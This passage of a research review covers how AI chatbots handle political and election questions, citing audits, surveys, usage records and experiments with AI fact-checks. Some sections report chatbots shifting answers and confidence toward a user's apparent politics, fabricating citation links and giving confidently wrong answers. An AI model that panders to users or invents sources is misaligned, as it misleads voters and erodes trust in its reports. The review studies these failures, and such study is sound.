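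In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on their training alone scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 at fact-checking. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant sources. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles related to each claim, the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

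Neither figure directly measures how often a chatbot would mislead someone. An answer of "Mostly True" where PolitiFact chose "True" gets no credit, though it would give a reader nearly the right idea. The 0.90 overstates the models' ability because the summaries came from the same organisation whose verdicts served as the answer key. Models can evidently find and apply a published verdict, but a claim that nobody has checked has no such article to retrieve. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better unaided.

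There is less evidence on open questions. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how three models handled party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. It found failures where the evidence was inconclusive and error patterns that differed by party.

### Why published error rates differ so much

Two other widely quoted audits found much higher failure rates. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and foreign affairs. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT,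 Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

| Audit | Material | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting questions | Any checkable error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Leading questions in English | Endorsing the false claim | 1% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Ordinary voting questions in English | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
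| de la Fuente and colleagues | Ordinary voting questions in English | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | Error, bias or poor source | 90% |

Much of the spread comes from how failure is defined. One of Forum AI's experts explains in *Voters are using AI to fact check* that an answer could fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. If 90% of answers failed in some way and 36% had a factual error, at least 54% failed only on bias or sourcing. Those failings matter, but a user who believed such an answer would not necessarily believe anything false.

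Long answers also fail more often than short ones if a single error counts as a failure. If answers make ten factual statements each, and every statement has an independent 96% chance of being right, about a third of the answers will contain at least one mistake. So answers could have a 36% error rate even if nearly all their individual statements are correct.

The choice of questions also affects the results. NewsGuard's testers pose as, for example, a voter or a concerned parent and test chatbots during breaking news, as Lawfare describes. Reliable reporting is scarce at that stage, and some of the falsehoods come from propaganda sites that imitate local newspapers. De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about claims that had mostly been in the news for years. They also tested systems that were about a year newer, so the gap between 35% and 1% reflects differences in both the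 questions and the models.

To judge participants' reliance on AI answers, an experimenter needs the error rate for the exact answers they saw, but a voter can only look for the audit whose questions are closest to their own. The 12% figure is a reasonable guide for a question about mail ballots in a state that has just changed its rules, but it is of little use for a question about whether immigration lowers wages.

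### The sources behind the answers

Links let users check an answer only if the pages exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 links from ten AI systems. It counted a link as fabricated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not work, including 3% to 13% that were fabricated. The two "deep research" agents, which run many searches to write a long report, fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search.

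The questions came from finance, science and technology, and most of the systems are now well out of date. The archive has gaps, so some links counted as fabricated may once have worked. The problem also looks fixable, since the share of broken links fell below 1% when Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing them.

A working link to a page that doesn't support the answer is harder to catch than a broken link, because the user has to read the page. States United cites a study commissioned by The New York Times that tested Google's AI summaries on general rather than political questions. The summaries made claims that their sources did not back up, at rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model.

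Even a page that supports the answer may be a poor source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening talks to join the European Union. A public information service at the University of Iceland was preparing to answer voters' questions with AI. The researchers generated 287 questions and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers and flagged unsuitable sources.

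Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they examined. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and the rest for irrelevant ones. Reviewers typically complained that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. The old articles drew far fewer flags, though reviewers could flag them only for being out of date. But answers based on the old articles addressed the question only 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. When they did address it, reviewers rated them about as accurate as the web answers and more often judged them fit to publish.

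The reviewers found no statistically significant difference between web answers with flagged sources and other answers in how often they addressed the question, stayed on topic or avoided invented content. A citizen who judged by the writing would have had little chance of spotting the weak sources. Telling the model which websites to prefer helped only slightly, raising the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%.

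Studies have found different political leans in the sources that AI answers cite. In the PolitiFact study, nearly 99% of the sources with a NewsGuard rating were generally credible, but the mix leaned left. In Iceland, 57% of the citations that researchers could match to a surveyed news outlet went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. De la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sites in answers about US voting rules, and 60% of citations went to government pages. Sources also vary by system. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, found that in answers about the 2026 Senate races, Grok favoured The New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. A lean in the sources does not establish a lean in the answers, since a partisan outlet can report a fact correctly.

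Users can take a lack of citations as a sign that an answer may be incomplete. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, only a third of the uncited answers to ordinary questions were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. The system had probably not searched the web for these answers. Otherwise, the number of citations doesn't help users judge accuracy. Of the six systems, GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources and Gemini the most, and they were the two most accurate.

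### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

Most audits send each question from a blank account with no earlier conversation, but real users reveal their views as they talk, and the system can adapt to them. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok for this adaptation. It used language models to play users with various political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without stating their ideology outright.

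Both chatbots adjusted to the user. They moved towards the persona's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing personas, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for extreme personas.

Agreement from a chatbot that has picked up on the user's politics deserves the same discount as agreement from one that favours her party, because both endorse more of the false claims that suit her. But she couldn't tell from a single conversation that the chatbot had done this, so she would probably change her beliefs too much.

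A chatbot that moves towards a user's view is not always at fault, because the user may be right. The problem is clearest when it moves towards opposite views of the same fact, since the two views cannot both be accurate. The personas were also simulated and may have signalled their politics more consistently than most people do. States United tried a related test with a Google account that had a history of browsing election-sceptic material. Google's switch to lists of links spoiled the comparison, because every response to that account was a list.

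### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with varying political slants and emotional charge. A language model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

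Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts, such as a request for an essay in favour of a policy and a request for one against it. A grading model compares the two replies for depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help, and checks whether each acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the system refused either request. Pairing helps because a short or grudging essay may seem acceptable until the reader compares it with a long, enthusiastic one for the other side.

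Both methods suit questions of value better than questions of fact, because neither checks answers against the facts. If two users ask whether immigration reduces the total number of jobs for citizens, one hoping for yes and the other for no, a good system gives both the same answer and disappoints one of them. A system that gave each user an equally polished case for their side would seem balanced but leave one of them misinformed. A system could also get settled facts wrong and show no lean, if its errors favoured each party equally often.

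The grader is another weak point, because a language model that applies the same standard of neutral wording as the tested model may overlook a slant that many voters would see. Both tests rely mainly on single prompts, so they would miss most of the drift that *AI Pandering* found over several turns. OpenAI's test also left out web search, although the choice of sources is one of the main ways a slant could enter an answer.

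### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An accurate confidence signal would let users tell good answers from bad ones. When a system gives its confidence as a percentage, auditors can easily test it by checking, for example, whether about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. But chatbots seldom give a percentage unprompted, so auditors of political answers mostly look at tone and at whether the chatbot says when it does not know.

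AI systems tend to be overconfident. De la Fuente and colleagues repeatedly saw them give definite answers, without warning the user, when the real answer was conditional or had recently changed. An earlier test of eight AI search tools, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*, found that they usually gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones, so subscribers who expected greater reliability could have been misled.

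The Icelandic study suggests that whether a model admits it lacks information depends partly on how the developer sets up the system. When the Gemini models had only the archive to work from, 87% of their failures to answer a question included an acknowledgement that information was lacking. When they could use the open web, none of the 19 failures that reviewers recorded did. A search of the whole web nearly always returns something on the topic, and the models wrote an answer from whatever they found. A small archive makes gaps easier to recognise but leaves many more questions unanswered.

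Pandering also undermines calibration. If a chatbot sounds sure of a fact when talking to a conservative and doubtful when talking to a liberal, at most one of those levels of confidence can match the strength of the evidence.

None of these audits observed anyone reading the answers. In Pennsylvania, every system wrongly stated, in at least one language, that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on its envelope was missing or incorrect. A voter who believed this would probably have dated the envelope carefully and lost nothing, but one who had already mailed an undated ballot might have assumed it would not count. An audit counts the answer as wrong in both cases and cannot show how many voters asked the question, what they believed beforehand or whether they checked the answer with an election office.

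## Surveys and usage records of how people treat AI answers

Surveys give a rough idea of how many voters take political questions to AI. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Among those who used chatbots, 32% said they had used one to research politics or current affairs before the election, which comes to 13% of eligible voters.

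The UK AI Security Institute, which led the research, describes these people as seeking information directly relevant to their vote. Some may only have been following the news, since the category included all current affairs. When respondents listed their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots, 54% named television and 29% named internet search.

In late September 2026, before the US midterms, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% said yes. Fewer said they had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%) or to decide whom to vote for (10%).

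Other surveys that year produced quite different figures. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* reports a survey of 1,000 US adults, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a poll of 1,892 people by the firm Change Research. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, covers news use around the world in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

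| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, March 2026 | US adults | Ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | about 44% |
| Labow, September 2026 | US adults | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, May 2026 | US registered voters | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
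| Reuters Institute, 2026 | People in dozens of countries | Use chatbots for news every week | 10% |

The figures probably differ mostly because the survey questions were worded differently. The highest figure counts anyone who ever uses a chatbot for politics, while the 15% counts only use related to candidates in one election. The AP-NORC figure combines people who had used AI with people who only intended to.

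About 24% of Verasight's respondents use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. Researchers have also counted 1.67 million public requests of this kind to AI on the social network X. Another 8% of Verasight's respondents gather information to win an argument. Little and Nunnari's experiments suggest that this group may weigh the answers less fairly.

People with strong political views are also more likely to use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute found that 16% of people who placed themselves very far to the left and 15% of those very far to the right did so weekly, compared with 10% overall. It attributes this partly to their greater interest in news. If chatbots pander most to users with extreme views, as the tests with simulated users found, the people most exposed to pandering are also among the most likely to get news from chatbots.

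### What people say about trust

In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. Only 20% said it was easy to verify whether such information is accurate.

Chatbot users think much better of chatbots than non-users do. In the British survey, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information called them accurate, and 62% considered them politically neutral. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Low trust among the general population therefore comes largely from non-users and is a poor guide to how a user will treat an answer.

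The difference in trust between users and non-users has several possible causes. Using a chatbot may increase trust, but people who already trust chatbots are more likely to start, and those who have a bad experience may stop. Users also choose which questions to ask. Someone might ask about an unfamiliar ballot measure but never about abortion, on which she has already made up her mind. Her high opinion of the chatbot would then be based on questions where she had little reason to reject its answers.

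The 87% does not measure accuracy either. An Arizona voter who received the outdated deadline for fixing a ballot signature could have left satisfied. Unless she later learned of the mistake, she would have told a pollster that the chatbot was accurate.

### Claimed and measured clicks

In the summer of 2025, the pollster YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to a web search in the previous week. Half of those people said they trusted such answers. When asked how often they clicked the links in them, 33% said always or often, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

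Among people who trusted the answers, 46% said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. If people clicked mainly to settle their doubts, the doubters should have clicked more. The Reuters Institute suggests that users may instead follow links to learn more, or that people who click come to trust the answers because the sources support them. Doubters may also skip the AI answer and check claims in the ordinary search results, which would be reasonable, but the question about links in the answer would not capture this.

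Many respondents said in written comments that they treated AI as a first pass and then consulted other sources, especially on health and politics. The survey gives no figure for how often they did this with political answers.

Browsing records show far fewer clicks than people claim. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 these adults made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results.

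| What the user did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The survey's 33% is a share of people and the browsing study's 1% is a share of page visits, so the two are not directly comparable. But if a third of users clicked on half the AI answers they saw, nobody else ever clicked, and everyone saw equally many answers, about 16% of visits would lead to a click, far more than 1%. The Reuters Institute calls its results broadly in line with web-tracking data, which seems generous given this gap. It seems more likely that many people overestimate how often they check, or give the answer that makes them look careful.

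The 1% is probably slightly too low because the researchers recorded only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, when some sources may have changed. But adding clicks on ordinary results brings the total to only about 9%, well below 16%.

Google's AI summaries may not fully explain why users click fewer links when one appears. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search, such as questions, and a person who wants a single fact may have no reason to open a page. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the search and for differences between individuals, and users still clicked less when a summary appeared. They caution that the data are observational and cannot establish cause. In the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 60% of searches that began with a question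 word produced a summary, compared with 18% of all searches. A voter who types a full question is therefore much more likely to see one than the overall rate suggests.

ChatGPT users rarely follow links either. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. It found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. In July 2025, 1.3% of messages to ChatGPT led to such a visit. Many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks such as writing or coding, where there may be nothing to click, so the rate for factual questions could be higher. The Google figure is about twice the 15% in the table, partly because the two studies count different things. One search can involve several visits to a results page, and a single click is enough for the whole search to count.

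All these totals combine political questions with questions on other topics. A low click rate also doesn't by itself show overreliance, because a user who already knows the answer is right has no need to click, and others may check later, on another device or by asking a friend.

People may click through from an AI answer for reasons other than doubt. Among those who click from chatbots to news sources, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they wanted more detail, the most common reason. But they were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

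Usage records from Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists, also suggest that people click for reasons other than doubt. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives an average click rate of 5.5% for reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality. If people asking about politics behave the same way, they check good answers more often than poor ones, even though the poor ones need more checking. A rise in clicks after a redesign might then mean only that the answers had become more interesting.

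### Requests for evidence and challenges in real conversations

A user who doubts an answer can also question the chatbot directly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how often people do so in two large collections of conversations. ShareChat supplied publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat supplied ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to the collection of their data. Together they provided 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message.

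A language model sorted the user's messages into four groups:

- Checking means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "What is your source?"
- Challenging means disputing the answer or proposing a correction. A message that also asks for evidence still counts as challenging.
- Accepting means carrying on without visibly questioning the answer. The user need not say that they agree.
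- The remaining messages do not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, or are too ambiguous to classify.

Suppose a chatbot says that immigration has little effect on overall employment. A user who replies "Are you sure?" would be checking the answer, and one who replies "No, it takes jobs from citizens" would be challenging it. One who asks "What about wages?" would normally be accepting it.

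Users checked or challenged the AI's answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 messages that responded to a checkable answer. Biswas and Lin call both behaviors scrutiny. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. A model labeled the messages, and a human who reviewed a sample agreed with 89% of its checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels. Nobody measured how many such messages the model missed, so the true rate could be higher.

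The finding that users question more than a quarter of AI answers applies only to answers that received a reply. People who stop writing may be convinced, bored or already checking elsewhere. People may also be more likely to share a conversation publicly when they have caught the chatbot in a mistake.

Biswas and Lin then compared the answers that users went on to check or challenge with those they accepted. The table gives relative risk ratios, which show how the number of checks or challenges per acceptance differs when an answer has a particular feature. If users normally challenged 20 answers for every 100 they accepted, a ratio of 2.09 would mean about 42 challenges per 100 acceptances for answers with that feature. The comparisons adjust for topic, answer length, AI system and other factors.

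| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at least part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Includes a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests checking the information | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Refers to research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Uses confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Expressions of uncertainty were only weakly related to scrutiny. In conversations that began as requests for information, the category closest to political fact-finding, both ratios were 1.08. Confident wording did not clearly discourage checking either, since its ratio of 0.96 was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

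These ratios do not show what would happen if a developer added a hedge or a link. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have had doubts anyway. Users may object to a refusal simply because they didn't get what they asked for. Chatbots may also include links more often when a user has already demanded sources, which could help explain why scrutiny was more common after answers with web addresses.

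The findings on links are also a weak guide to current systems. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a visible web address, while 31.9% appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, or about 21% after correcting for false matches. Some of the original links are probably missing, because the ChatGPT and Gemini records do not preserve sources as the Perplexity and Grok records do. By contrast, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, which cited an average of about 7 to 15 sources per answer. Users of those systems have many more pages they could check, but they may not open them.

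Users checked or challenged answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny had users checking or challenging answers in more than 70% of exchanges. After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Most of this difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, so it arose mainly because some conversations contained more challenges throughout, rather than because one challenge led to another.

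Biswas and Lin did not judge whether the answers were right, so they counted a user who caught an error the same as one who rejected a settled fact. A conversation full of challenges could therefore reflect either blanket dismissal or repeated mistakes by the chatbot. They also had no separate category for politics, so it is unclear whether people question political answers more than other answers.

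Another weakness of checking an answer within a conversation is that the user is asking the same system that gave it. If a chatbot adapts to the user's politics, it may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and the user may take this as proof that they were right.

Usage records also don't show what the user privately believes. A voter who reads that immigration has little effect on overall employment and then asks about wages counts as accepting the answer, but he may have already believed it, been persuaded by it, or thought it was nonsense and moved on.

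## Experiments with AI fact-checks of political headlines and posts

Experiments can measure people's beliefs, which usage records don't capture. Typically, researchers show people political headlines or posts, give some participants an AI fact-check, and ask everyone what they believe. A 2023 experiment found no overall benefit from the fact-checks, but later experiments with newer systems mostly found that they help when their verdicts are right.

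### ChatGPT's verdicts in 2023

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics. Half were true and half false, and half favoured each party. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, yes or no, and the others said whether they would share it. The experiment took place in 2023 and used a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web.

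One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, and a third could click a button to reveal it. A fourth saw fact-checks written by a person. To get ChatGPT's answers, the researchers told it they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. They then sorted the answers into three verdicts.

| Headlines | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
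|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its answers did not improve people's discernment. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw every ChatGPT answer than among those who saw only headlines, though this difference could be due to chance. It was 0.3 points lower among people who could click a button to see the answers. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

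ChatGPT correctly identified 18 false headlines, but these verdicts had no statistically significant effect on belief, and even the human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines. Of the 18.1 points that the human fact-checks added, 15.6 came from greater belief in true headlines. Participants mostly needed help recognising true news, but ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines.

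The AI's answers on six headlines account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by about 12.8 points. Those four were a fifth of the true headlines, so this lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. Belief in the two false headlines on which it gave an unsure answer rose by 9.1 points, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. The other 34 headlines account for the remaining point.

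This breakdown was exploratory, and the finding about unsure verdicts on false headlines comes from only two headlines. People may also have had better reason to believe those two than the result suggests. ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones, so an unsure verdict was 6.5 times as likely for a true headline as for a false one. Under Bayes' rule, someone who thought a headline 40% likely to be true should have raised that to about 81% after an unsure verdict. A user who knew this record could have judged 34 of the 40 headlines correctly by rejecting those ChatGPT called false and accepting the rest.

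Participants had no way to know the model's record on these headlines, and it would not hold for other headlines. DeVerna and colleagues note that the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so the model was less likely to have been trained on them. If the true headlines had been older, "unsure" might have meant something quite different.

Among people who could choose whether to see the fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who opened the check were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not. The check probably did not cause this difference. People may have opened checks on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the verdict. That would be underreliance, but this design cannot show that it happened because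 people chose which checks to open.

The comparison with human fact-checks also needs care. The researchers added that group about a year later, at reviewers' request. Its members did not know who had written the checks, while the other groups knew that theirs came from ChatGPT. The human checks always gave the right verdict and also commented on the publisher's reputation. The results show that accurate fact-checks can help, but not that people prefer a human author.

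### Fact-checks on request on X

Users of X can ask for an AI fact-check by tagging a chatbot in a reply to a post. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events. Indicator, a news site, reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

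People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both parties' supporters were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, in line with earlier research using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people. Those accounts' posts may contain more errors, though a Republican might take the difference in ratings as evidence of bias.

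When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other false, so at least one of them was wrong. In the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply. Because Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity, some partisans who check the same post will get opposite answers.

Renault and colleagues also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings matched a fact-checker's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface matched the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers matched one another.

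In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, seeing AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. The effects were similar in size to those in studies of professional fact-checking. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to verdicts when they knew the verdicts came from Grok, but this partisan difference did not appear when the source was named as Perplexity.

The two bots agreed with the fact-checkers at similar rates, so users have little reason to treat them differently based on overall accuracy. Both bots rated Republican posts inaccurate more often, which is evidence against a simple pro-Republican bias in Grok, though some participants may have suspected one.

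Later requests show how often people doubt true claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Perplexity judged some of the same posts as a check and, excluding those it could not resolve, agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

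Other fact-checking systems rarely confirm true claims. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of verdicts from 39 professional organisations were "true". Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate. AI fact-checks could therefore help by confirming true claims, where DeVerna and colleagues' participants had the most to gain. But only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives doubtful readers little to check.

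### Fact-checkers with a political leaning

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether people would accept fact-checks from a chatbot that leaned towards the other party. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One drew on left-leaning news sites and was told to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Each began its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", then explained the verdict and cited sources.

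The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then had at least one exchange about each headline with one of two chatbots and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, each for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight. The researchers listed some of the news outlets that each chatbot would use, but did not label the chatbots left or right.

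| Headline | Verdict | Trust change, both chatbots | Trust change, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the AI correctly called it true, which is clear overreliance. People were harder to persuade that a false headline was true. In the first experiment, a "true" verdict raised trust in false headlines half as much as in true ones, and in the second, a quarter as much. False headlines started with lower trust and so had more room to rise, so the smaller increase suggests that people were using some judgement of their own.

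These figures have two weaknesses. The wrong verdicts were the chatbots' own mistakes, so the headlines they misjudged may have been harder to judge. Also, no comparison group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked the same question again after a conversation that seemed designed to change the answer.

A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, even in true headlines, although the changes were not always statistically significant. In 2023, by contrast, such verdicts raised trust in false headlines. The meaning of the verdict may have changed. GPT-3.5 often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it, which is weak evidence about a recent event. A chatbot that has just searched the web and found no confirmation gives the reader some reason for doubt. Because the search and the wording changed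 together, these results don't show how hedged wording affects trust in general.

A chatbot's political leaning made little difference. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose less when both the headline and the chatbot seemed politically distant from the participant. Leaning had no such effect on trust in false headlines. These results are somewhat at odds with the polarised response to Grok, but Grok has a public reputation, while participants knew these chatbots only from a list of news outlets and a few answers.

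When people could choose, 89% of liberals took the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. Those conservatives got slightly less accurate labels for true headlines. The right-leaning chatbot labelled 80% to 86% of them correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one.

Both chatbots had a good chance of finding a published fact-check, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and the chatbots were told to cite such sites where possible. Systems may do worse on claims that nobody has checked yet. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and found multiple errors.

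People can judge headlines more accurately with a chatbot's help without learning to judge them alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people classified news headlines and images as real or fake over a month. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had AI assistance, but on new items without it, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The study was small, but it suggests that some users may come to depend on the chatbot.

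### Republicans and Trump's statements

People may also respond to who did the checking. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tested this on 1,450 Republicans in September 2025. They scrolled through an imitation of Facebook in which fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Twelve of the 17 posts contained misleading statements and five contained true ones. Some posts carried a label attributed at random to independent fact-checkers, other users or AI.

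Hegemann measured engagement, meaning whether a participant reacted to, shared or commented on a post. The main analysis covered the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post.

| Label on a misleading post | Engagement |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Independent fact-checkers | 56.5% |
| Other users | 55.4% |
| AI | 55.2% |

The AI label reduced engagement by 2.3 percentage points, or about one fewer interaction for every 43 labelled posts. It did slightly better than the fact-checkers' label, and this difference held up in several alternative analyses. The label from other users also did better than the fact-checkers' label, but that difference did not hold up. Hegemann concludes that independent fact-checkers did not influence engagement, but this conclusion depends on leaving out people who never engaged. With all 1,450 participants included, the fact-checkers' label had a statistically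 significant effect of 1.5 points.

Labels also made participants more discerning about which posts they engaged with, not just warier of all posts. Participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with misleading ones when there were no labels, and about 4.4 points more often when there were.

In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Hegemann notes that a 2020 study found that AI labels instead made Republicans more willing to share false stories, so attitudes to AI may have changed. The generic label "AI" may also provoke less suspicion than the name of a company's chatbot.

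Engagement with a post doesn't reliably show whether someone believes it. People may share a post they doubt because it supports their side, or comment on one to dispute it. The experiment also did not include wrong labels, so it cannot show whether incorrect AI labels would mislead Republicans.

### What could explain the different results

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | AI checker | What participants saw | Outcome |
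|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | GPT-3.5 without search | A fixed answer, automatic or on request | Belief or willingness to share, yes or no |
| Renault and colleagues | Grok and Perplexity | Fact-checks with the model named or unnamed | Accuracy of beliefs |
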